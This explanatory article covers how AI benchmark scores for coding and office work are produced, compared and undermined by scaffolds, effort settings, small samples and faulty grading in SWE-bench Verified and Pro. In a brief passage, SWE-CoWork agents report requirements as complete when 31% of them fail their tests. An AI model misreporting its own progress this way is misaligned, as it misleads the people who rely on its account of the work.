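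An evaluator can relate model ratings to human performance by including human work in the comparisons and giving it a set rating. The Remote Labor Index sets its human baseline at 1,000, so a model rated 800 would have an expected score of 0.24 against the professionals. GDPval-AA had no such baseline at the time of Brand and Burnham's review, so nobody could convert its ratings into the win-or-tie rates that OpenAI reports. Brand and Burnham could only infer that Claude Opus 4.6, which was well ahead of GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA, might have scored above 74% in an official OpenAI evaluation.

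On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GDPval-AA version 2.1 from its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* still lists it as an additional evaluation. Other tests of office work now make up a quarter of the index, and AA-Briefcase has the largest weight among them, at 15%.

According to Artificial Analysis, AA-Briefcase projects would last several weeks and contain many linked tasks and thousands of source files. The grading combines criteria with head-to-head comparisons, so it covers both factual accuracy and the quality of the analysis and presentation. The tasks are private, unlike those in GDPval-AA. Developers may list GDPval, GDPval-AA or AA-Briefcase in their tables under office work or "knowledge work," but the three scores are not interchangeable.

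### APEX-Agents and grading by rubric

GDPval gives a model only the files it needs, whereas a junior banker or lawyer often has to find them first. In APEX-Agents, the model has to find the files itself. Professionals build a project with its own files and software, then write several tasks that draw on it. The file systems contain duplicates, half-finished work and material from unrelated projects.

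One task is to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The agent is given information about the breach and articles about GDPR, but also files on another client and on privacy laws from outside the EU. It has no web access. About 90% of the tasks, including this one, ask for a written answer, and the rest ask for a file.

A judge model grades each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A rubric for the data breach might require the answer to identify which records could reveal someone's identity, apply the correct definition, reach the right conclusion and mention an important exception. The top score of 30% that Brand and Burnham reported counts a task only if the answer meets every criterion, so an answer that meets three of these four gets no credit. Mercor also publishes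 the average share of criteria met, and the same answer would score 75% on that measure.

Unlike an Elo rating, neither figure depends on how other models do. A rubric also makes judging easier, because checking whether an answer contains a particular fact takes less expertise than deciding which of two memos is better. Brand and Burnham thought the method was reasonable for APEX-Agents for this reason. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of. An answer could meet all four criteria and still contain a serious mistake that none of them covers, which an expert comparing two complete memos might notice.

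Two features of the original design probably lowered scores. The task writers used AI models to help make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this had moved the tasks away from normal work. They also suspected that the scaffold limited the models' performance. It offered 79 tools, many of them wrappers around common Python software that the models could already use. An agent had to learn the new commands and manage the list of tools before it could start the work.

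The clutter makes the setting more realistic, but still much simpler than a workplace. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which introduces a competing test, points out that each APEX-Agents environment represents a project rather than a company. Every task in an environment draws on the same pool of material, with no dates and no differences in what each employee can see. In a real law firm, the key document might have arrived yesterday, or only a colleague might have permission to open it.

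### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from jobs that freelancers had already completed. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they worked with 358 freelancers on Upwork, starting with 550 projects and keeping 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200, so a few large jobs raise the averages.

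The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. They exclude jobs that involve physical labor or direct contact with the client, and jobs whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham add that evaluators had to be able to judge the result by looking or listening. This requirement explains why so many of the projects involve design, video, music or 3D models, and why a score on the index is weak evidence of ability in, for instance, accounting.

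Each agent receives the client's brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare its work on each project with what the freelancer delivered. They judge whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Each evaluator gives a 1 if the work fails this standard, a 2 if it meets it and a 3 if it exceeds it, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3.

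Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher figure is not strong evidence that evaluators would agree on work close to the professional standard, because high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would still agree about 95% of the time.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The most common problems were poor quality, which affected 45.6% of the failed projects, and incomplete work, which affected 35.7%. Some videos stopped early, and the design of some houses changed between 3D views. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Elo ratings were useful because they showed that newer models produced better work than older ones, even though nearly all of it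 still failed.

The automation rate then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.75% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.17%. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety added GPT-5.5 at 6.25%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.33% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Fable 5's score represents 38 successes on 240 projects, up from six at launch. If the projects are treated as a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 is roughly 12% to 21%, so the increase since launch is much too large to be chance. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is only five projects, which could be chance.

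Better models and changes to the set-up both contributed to the rise. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. According to Brand and Burnham, they also had a one-hour time limit and little of the software they needed. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when needed, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety also switched to the model developers' own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and added a tool for controlling the screen. It found that using a second agent to criticize the work before submission improved the results.

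Some of the scores help to separate these causes. Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first agents but scored only 3.75%, so those two changes alone can't have raised scores much. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same scaffold, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high. Its budget was three times as large, but mainly because that model costs more per unit of text, so most of the gap probably comes from the model. It is harder to tell how much of the full rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from the models, because the older scores come from older set-ups.

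Even the best work often has visible faults. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In another, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture it delivered of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was rough and had no surface textures.

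### When a judge model graded the freelance projects

The fake bathroom picture also shows why automatic grading is difficult. The picture looks impressive on its own, so a judge would have to open the 3D file to discover the problem. The Center for AI Safety built a judge agent that could do this. It opened both versions in the appropriate software, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work.

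The researchers adjusted the judge's acceptance threshold using four older systems. Human evaluators had passed 3.3% of those systems' projects, and the adjusted judge passed about 3%. The researchers then applied the same threshold to two newer models that the judge had not graded before. The judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and gave Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%.

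The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical orders. This makes it useful for telling which of several models is better. But it greatly overstated the improvement from the older systems to the newer ones. The pass rate rose about sixfold according to the judge, but only about doubled according to human evaluators. A judge that matches people on today's models may therefore need to be checked against people again when better models arrive.

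Not every judge model may inflate scores threefold. The Center for AI Safety attributes the inflation to the judge's weak skills with professional software, and a judge needs few of those skills to check a written legal answer against a rubric. The result is most worrying for tests where the work is visual or spread across complicated files.

### Longer projects were not harder

In the Remote Labor Index, the models' success rates stayed flat or increased slightly as human completion time rose. In GDPval, by contrast, win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and declined steadily after that. METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, depends on longer tasks being harder.

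The variety of the freelance projects likely explains this. A skilled professional can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but current models can't do it well. Yet models can take minutes to produce some digital art or code that would take a person hours. Within one kind of work, longer projects may still be harder, but the kinds of work differ so much that this has little effect on the overall result.

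The Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon would describe these results poorly. Under METR's formula, the time horizon is the project length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, which can be meaningless when the curve is nearly flat. For example, if a curve predicts success on 21% of one-hour projects and 16% of 29-hour projects, the time horizon is less than a hundredth of a second.

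### Whole workdays

An office worker usually has several duties at once, and new ones arrive during the day. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests how an agent handles this in 56 simulated companies, each with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent works through a nine-hour day of routine duties and also has to advance a project that involves several departments. Only colleagues can complete some parts of the project, so the agent has to request those parts in time.

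Software checks the results at the end, including whether the agent met its deadlines and whether it did anything the company prohibits. A day counts as solved only if the agent completed every required duty and took no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Of the 18 models, 13 solved fewer than 20%.

This all-or-nothing rule makes small differences in reliability look large. Suppose a day has 20 duties, and a mistake on one doesn't affect the others. An agent that handles each duty correctly 98% of the time would solve 67% of the days, but one that does so 90% of the time would solve only 12%. An agent can therefore do most of the work correctly and still score low on ORGWorld. Whether that is good enough depends on the job, since an employer might forgive a late reply but not an unauthorized payment.

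Scores for partial and complete success can differ widely on the same test. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents vague instructions and had them collect a coding project's requirements from simulated colleagues and workplace records before writing the code. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests for new behavior but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Giving two of the models all the requirements at the start raised the share of tests passed by about 16 percentage points but did not increase the number of completed assignments, so vague instructions were only part of the problem. The agents also left work unfinished, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests.

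ORGWorld's simulated colleagues are easier to test with than real ones, but they are more predictable. According to *CoworkerBench* (2026), another test of simulated workdays, they follow scripts that the designers wrote. Scripts help give every model the same conditions. Real colleagues may misunderstand a request, confidently give a wrong answer or change their minds, and an agent that does well with scripted colleagues may not handle that as well.

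## Finding out how a reported score was obtained

Before a developer can put a score in a table, it has to choose a scaffold, decide how long the model may work and settle which results to publish. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the model that the company released on November 9, 2026, has a fairly typical table. It compares the new model with two other Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. These are the coding and office-work rows:

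| Test | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% (xhigh effort) | 42.8% | 41.1% (medium effort) | 45.5% | 32.4% (xhigh effort) |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 56.3% |
| AutomationBench | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% | 42.5% | 31.4% |
| AA-Briefcase, rubric | 66.1% | 52.0% | 61.8% | 61.2% | 61.5% |
| AA-Briefcase, Elo | 1785 | 1569 | 1611 | 1800 | 1669 |
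| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% (high effort) | 20.8% | none | 21.3% | 17.9% |

FrontierSWE is another coding test, and AutomationBench covers business workflows. Anthropic explains under the table that each model ran at its highest available effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons as it works, unless a cell has a different label. The Claude models also ran with their safeguards on, which are filters that block or reroute dangerous requests. Anthropic refers readers to the system card, a long technical document that accompanies the model, for the rest of the method.

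In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) counts either Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 (the same model with different safeguards) as leading on 13 of the full table's 15 lines. But Carbon has no score on seven of the lines, and three lines have scores only for Anthropic's own models.

The most surprising figure is Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, where the best score in July was 15.8%. Every score in that row corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240 (99 for Fable 5.2 and 43 for Fable 5.1), so the scores probably cover the full set. But the notes under the table don't include the budget, the scaffold or the graders. The graders matter because the Center for AI Safety's judge model gave two earlier models more than twice the automation rates that human evaluators did. Anyone relying on the 41.3% should first find out whether people graded the work.

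Multiplying a reported score by the number of tasks can show that it didn't come from a single run of the full benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified would mean solving 404.5 of the 500 tasks, so it must be an average over several runs or a score on a smaller set.

In the two AA-Briefcase lines, the choice of measure changes which model ranks higher. Carbon, the new model, scores slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on the rubric, but its Elo rating is 189 points lower. Under the standard Elo formula, that gives Carbon an expected score of 0.25 in a direct comparison. Anthropic published both measures, including the one on which Carbon did worse.

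### Effort, time and money

A higher effort setting costs more but doesn't always produce a better score. Anthropic's system card gives FrontierCode 2.0 results at several effort settings. Franzen reports some of them, and Aleinikov's (2026) blog post about the release, *Claude Fable 5.2*, adds others.

| Model and effort | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | Close to Opus 5.5's | $6.72 |
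| Fable 5.2, xhigh | 49.1% | $14.19 |
| Fable 5.2, max | 45.7% | $44.70 |
| Opus 5.5, max | 45.5% | $12.82 |

At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 was almost level with Opus 5.5 and cost more than three times as much. Its 3.6-point lead in the release table comes from the xhigh setting. At high effort, it roughly matched Opus 5.5 at about half the cost, which would matter more to some customers than the lead. Carbon ran at medium effort, and the table has no note explaining why, so 41.1% may not be Carbon's best score.

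*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, uses a simpler rule and reports the highest score at any effort setting. Picking the best of several runs inflates a score slightly even if the settings make no difference. Suppose a model would average 70% at each of five effort settings, and chance varies each run's score with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the five runs would then average about 71.2%.

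Limits on time or turns can distort a comparison much more. OpenAI tested whether its models could exploit 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5%. According to a footnote, the older model scored low because of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and it reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about 3.4 times that figure.

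Some published figures let a reader compare both the scores and the time taken to reach them. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well models operate ordinary computer programs. OpenAI estimates that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, so Astra's higher score did not come from spending more time on each task.

Top scores can also require more time and money than most people would spend. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). It also produced almost four times as much text as the median model. Its score is therefore not a good guide to the quality of its work when a user gives it two minutes and a dollar.

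### Scaffolds, prompts and missing tasks

A different scaffold can change a model's score by more than the gap between two leading models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. By comparison, Fable 5.2 leads the next model by 3.6 points on FrontierCode and 4.4 points on FrontierSWE. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both date from 2025, and newer models may be less sensitive to the scaffold, but a reader can't assume that they are.

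A change of scaffold can also look like progress in the models. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so scores from before and after the upgrade may differ because of the scaffold rather than the models.

Even if every model is given the same scaffold, that scaffold may suit one model better than another. Letting each developer use its own scaffold is closer to what customers get, but then the score measures the whole product rather than the model alone. Either choice is reasonable if the developer states it. A comparison is much harder to interpret if one model had a scaffold tuned by its developer and its rivals had a generic one.

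Instructions raise a similar problem. For FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra message telling it to avoid unrelated cleanup, create few test files and follow the project's conventions. FrontierCode grades several of these things, so the message probably helped. OpenAI says in its defense that it uses a similar message in Codex, its coding product, and that it didn't optimize the wording for the test. The score may therefore be a fair guide to Astra's work in Codex, but it is less useful for comparing Astra with models that didn't get the message.

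Scores on even simple question-and-answer tests depend on the set-up. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a report on Epoch AI's analysis, says that one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the configuration. Scores for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also depend on which company hosts the model. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others, because of faults such as cut-off answers and wrongly transmitted settings.

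Developers sometimes leave out tasks, too. The Decoder notes that OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. That range is small, but it could reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

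Safeguards can lower a score without changing the underlying model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, according to R&D World (2026). When a task triggered a safety filter, Fable 5 handed the rest of the work to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's score is therefore the better guide to what the model can do, though Fable 5's is more useful to ordinary customers.

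### Who tested the rivals

A developer knows its own model best and has little reason to spend weeks finding the ideal settings for a competitor's, so it matters where the competitors' scores come from. In Anthropic's FrontierCode row, the figures for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra match those that Cognition, which runs the test, published in October. On AutomationBench, Anthropic and OpenAI both list Astra at 41.4% and Fable 5.1 at 31.4%. The two companies probably relied on a common source or on each other's figures for these rows.

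Developers' tables don't always agree on a model's score. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific research tasks, OpenAI lists Astra at 64.6% and Anthropic lists it at 68.1%. Anthropic's figure is higher, so a discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean that a developer has put a rival's model at a disadvantage.

Scores in the same row may also come from slightly different versions of a test. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, the Claude scores in OpenAI's table come from a version with three changes made by Anthropic. For OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI used Claude scores obtained with the official settings rather than with Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. On two other tests, the scores listed under Fable come from Mythos. OpenAI also left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science tests because they refused most of the questions. All of this is in the footnotes, so someone who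 reads only the numbers will miss it.

### What happens when outsiders repeat the tests

Outside checks have mostly matched developers' own scores, at least on one simple test. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on eight leading models, each from a different developer, and found no statistically significant differences from the published scores. GPT-5, for instance, scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's runs, compared with a published 85.7%.

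The comparison rules out large exaggeration more convincingly than small exaggeration. Seven of the eight scores came from the developers, and the score for Mistral's model came from a third party. Six of the seven developer scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven was about 1.1 points. Each of Epoch AI's results had a standard error of two to three points, so comparing one model at a time would usually not reveal a difference that small. If the seven differences are independent, their average has a standard error of about one point, so it could be due to chance.

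GPQA Diamond also gives developers less room to influence the result than a coding or office-work test does, because the model only has to answer multiple-choice questions. In one case, though, Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of three points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts or the setting that controls randomness.

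There is less evidence for tests of agents. The Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's reported SWE-bench Pro results for GPT-5.4 using Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported the scores honestly, but it doesn't show that the model would do as well in another scaffold.

An independent score can also seem to contradict a developer's claim when they measure different things. Meta introduced the models Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full in its October 12, 2026 announcement, *Muse Wonder*, and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index, far below Fable 5.2 at 65. That gap is a reason not to read Meta's claim as one about overall ability. It doesn't refute the claim about agent tasks, because the index combines several kinds of test and Artificial Analysis had not tested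 Muse Wonder Full.

### Which results developers publish

A table of scores can mislead even if every score in it is accurate. Suppose two equally good models take the same 20 tests, and each wins ten by chance. If each developer publishes only the ten tests that its own model won, each table will show that developer's model ahead on every test.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied which benchmarks developers cite when announcing models. They read the announcements of 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 prominent developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and manually recorded every benchmark they mentioned. They found 231 benchmarks across 112 of the releases, while the other 27 highlighted none. They then classified each benchmark by what its creators said it measured, to compare this with the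 developers' descriptions.

Most of the benchmarks were of little use for comparing companies. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. Even the most common benchmark, the mathematics exam AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. SWE-bench Verified was the seventh most common. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created.

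The developers also described the same tests in different ways. The LiveCodeBench paper presents the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it did so. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills, and xAI at one point moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence." A high score listed under "reasoning" may therefore come from a coding test.

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. Their data show the fragmentation clearly, but the motive is harder to establish, because the fragmentation could also arise from different kinds of model needing different tests and from new tests replacing ones that have become too easy. The study left out technical documents such as model cards, where a developer may have published less flattering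 results. The researchers also couldn't see scores that developers never published, which would be the most direct evidence of selection.

The two 2026 releases fit the same pattern. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 share no coding test in the same version, partly because FrontierCode 2.0 came out after OpenAI's announcement. Developers do publish some unfavorable comparisons. OpenAI listed Astra at 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, next to 65.0% for Fable 5.1. A reader can limit the effect of selection by first deciding which tests matter for their purpose, then looking up each model's scores on them.

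### How much of a gap could be chance

Even a perfectly run test contains some luck, because a different set of equally suitable tasks would have given a somewhat different score. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so a plausible range is 76.5% to 83.5%. The margin for the difference between two such scores is larger because both are uncertain. If their errors are independent, it is √2 times as large, or about 5 points. Scores of 80% for one model and 77% for another are then weak evidence that the first is better.

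Smaller tests have wider margins. Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index, with a margin of 4.6 points either way, or about 11% to 20%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for low percentages, gives 12% to 21%. In the November table, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are one project apart on this test. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 20 points, and the margin on that difference is about 8 points, so chance in the selection of projects can't plausibly explain the lead.

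Treating two models' errors as independent usually exaggerates the uncertainty. Both models take the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores and leave the gap between them much the same. A task-by-task comparison takes advantage of this by ignoring the tasks that both models solve or both fail. Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 385:

| | B solves | B fails |
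|---|---|---|
| A solves | 375 | 25 |
| A fails | 10 | 90 |

Only 35 tasks separate the models, and A wins 25 of them. If b is the number of tasks that only A solves and c the number that only B solves, the margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The margin of error on the difference is 2.3 points here, compared with 5.1 points if the errors were independent, so A's three-point lead is larger than the margin. But how much the margin shrinks depends on how similar the models' results are. If A alone solved 55 tasks and B alone solved 40, the totals would be the same, but the margin would be 3.8 points and the lead could easily be chance.

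These margins are minimums in practice. They treat the tasks as independent, but SWE-bench Verified takes all its tasks from 12 projects, and a model's familiarity with one project may improve its results on many tasks at once. Repeated runs make a score steadier but don't make the tasks more representative. The formulas also don't account for grading errors or scaffold differences.

The release tables for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra contain no margins of error and no task-by-task results. A reader can therefore calculate only the wider margin, which treats the two scores as independent, and only for tests with a known number of tasks. Epoch AI publishes logs for most of the tests it runs itself, showing how it scored each answer, and anyone can use those logs to calculate the narrower margin.

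## Checking whether the grading is right

Hidden tests and human graders can make two kinds of mistake: they can reject correct work, which lowers a score, or accept wrong work, which raises it. A total can therefore look about right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose a model does correct work on a share p of the tasks, and the tests reject a share r of correct work and accept a share a of wrong work. Then

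score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks correctly, and the tests reject 10% of correct solutions and accept 40% of wrong ones. Its score would include 72% from correct solutions and 8% from wrong ones, for a total of 80%. That matches the model's true success rate, even though the tests misjudged 16% of the tasks. With the same error rates, a model that solves half the tasks would score 65%, so a real gap of 30 points would appear as 15. A perfect model would score only 90%.

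### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI looked for grading mistakes in SWE-bench Verified after progress slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It ran o3, one of its older models, 64 times and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any fault they reported.

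Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that weren't written in a particular way. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and rejected correct solutions that lacked functions the task description never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

One example of an overly narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagrams of a program to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who added this feature wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the project's tests load that function by name. The user's request doesn't mention the name, so a model could add the same feature with a differently named function and fail the tests.

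One task with overly wide tests comes from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. The issue reported that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic sometimes left out the solution zero. The programmer's pull request fixed this and two other problems. The benchmark's description covers only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three problems. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero but failed the tests for the other two problems.

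### A ceiling near 84%, and scores above it

The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that can't guess the unstated requirements should fail all 82, so it could score at most 83.6%, by solving the other 418. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, 2.7 points below that maximum.

Later models scored well above that level. In June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6%, Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, and the outside tester Vals AI got the same result for Fable 5. A score of 95.0% means that Fable 5 solved 475 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty.

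This is partly because many faulty tasks are hard but not impossible. OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible" and chose them because o3 solved them inconsistently. An unstated requirement may be the choice most programmers would make, or the surrounding code may suggest it.

An independent audit supports this explanation. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two AI models to review the description and tests for every task in SWE-bench Verified. They flagged a task only if both models marked its tests as rejecting some reasonable, correct solution. On tasks where the correct label was known, this method caught 89% of those whose tests human reviewers had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those that were fine. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks. The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the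 others.

Memorized answers could also explain some of the excess. OpenAI suspected memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and it found other signs that models had seen the answers in training. Tests that accept wrong work can't explain much of the excess, because the tests for nearly all of the 82 problems had the opposite fault of rejecting correct work.

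Scores above 84% on this test are therefore weak evidence of better programming. Fable 5 solved 32 more tasks than Opus 4.8. Some of that lead may come from better repairs, but better guesses about hidden requirements or better recall of the original fixes would also raise the score.

### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, after auditing the 731 public tasks and estimating that about 30% were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which the company then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave a count of 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their judgments gave a count of 249 (34.1%).

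Some tests were too strict or checked too little, and some task descriptions were misleading or left out requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalog. The description called for one space, but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to criticize SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder, its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the benchmark in Artificial Analysis' coding index, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. But outside audits also found widespread faults. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 258 of the public tasks (35%) as too strict, although they had no set of known good SWE-bench Pro tasks to check their error rate against. Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, reviewed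 individual attempts and concluded that the tests had wrongly passed or failed about a third of them, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

The benchmark's makers largely conceded the point in October by releasing a repaired version. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a paper from Scale AI and Reflection AI, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the public set. That share is much higher than OpenAI's 30%, but it includes many technical repairs to the grading software, such as running only the relevant tests to avoid running out of memory.

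| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description never states | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Description gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or computer set-up | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The first four rows, which cover faults in the descriptions and tests, add up to 212 tasks, or 29%. The makers and their critic therefore reached nearly the same figure, though they may not have counted exactly the same tasks.

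Not every broken task rejects correct work, so a score above 70% is possible even if 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI's engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and its AI agents did so for 4.1%. Excluding those tasks leaves about 23% to 25% that might reject correct work, which implies a ceiling of roughly 75% to 77%. The top score OpenAI reported in July, 80.3%, was still above that, and Morph has since listed a developer-reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. The possible explanations are the same as for SWE-bench Verified, and agents could also look up some of the original fixes during the test.

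### Tests that accept wrong work

Weak tests are harder to notice than overly strict ones because nobody complains when their solution passes. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the agent had to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests covered only error cases, and Dan and colleagues point out that a cache that never stored or found anything would have passed.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, tried to measure how common this is by strengthening the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They had an AI model write tests for code that the existing tests missed. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added a test to catch each one that passed. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All of these patches had passed the original tests.

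The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and scores fell by 14.6 points on average. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

Whether a rejected patch was actually wrong depends on what a correct solution has to handle. In one task, the agent had to change how Django passes a password to a database program. That program accepts only text, and 25 patches didn't convert the password to text first. They worked if the password was entered in the settings as text but would crash if it was entered as a number. The original test tried only the password "secret." A careful programmer might well handle numbers too, but the issue doesn't mention them, so another reviewer could call the new test too strict.

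Yu and colleagues had this problem too. They checked all 500 tasks, found that their new tests for 53 were tied to the reference solution, and corrected those tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the average fall to 11.2 points. An earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, called UTBoost, lowered scores by only 0.7 points on average, so the estimated fall varies widely with how hard researchers look and how strict they are.

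Aggarwal and Hu's experiment on strict tests had a similar limitation. They had an AI model loosen the tests of flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behavior, and about 61% passed. But when they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks also passed. In the examples they inspected, this was mostly because the looser tests missed real mistakes. They therefore treat the gains from regrading, typically 45 tasks or 9 points per agent, as an upper limit.

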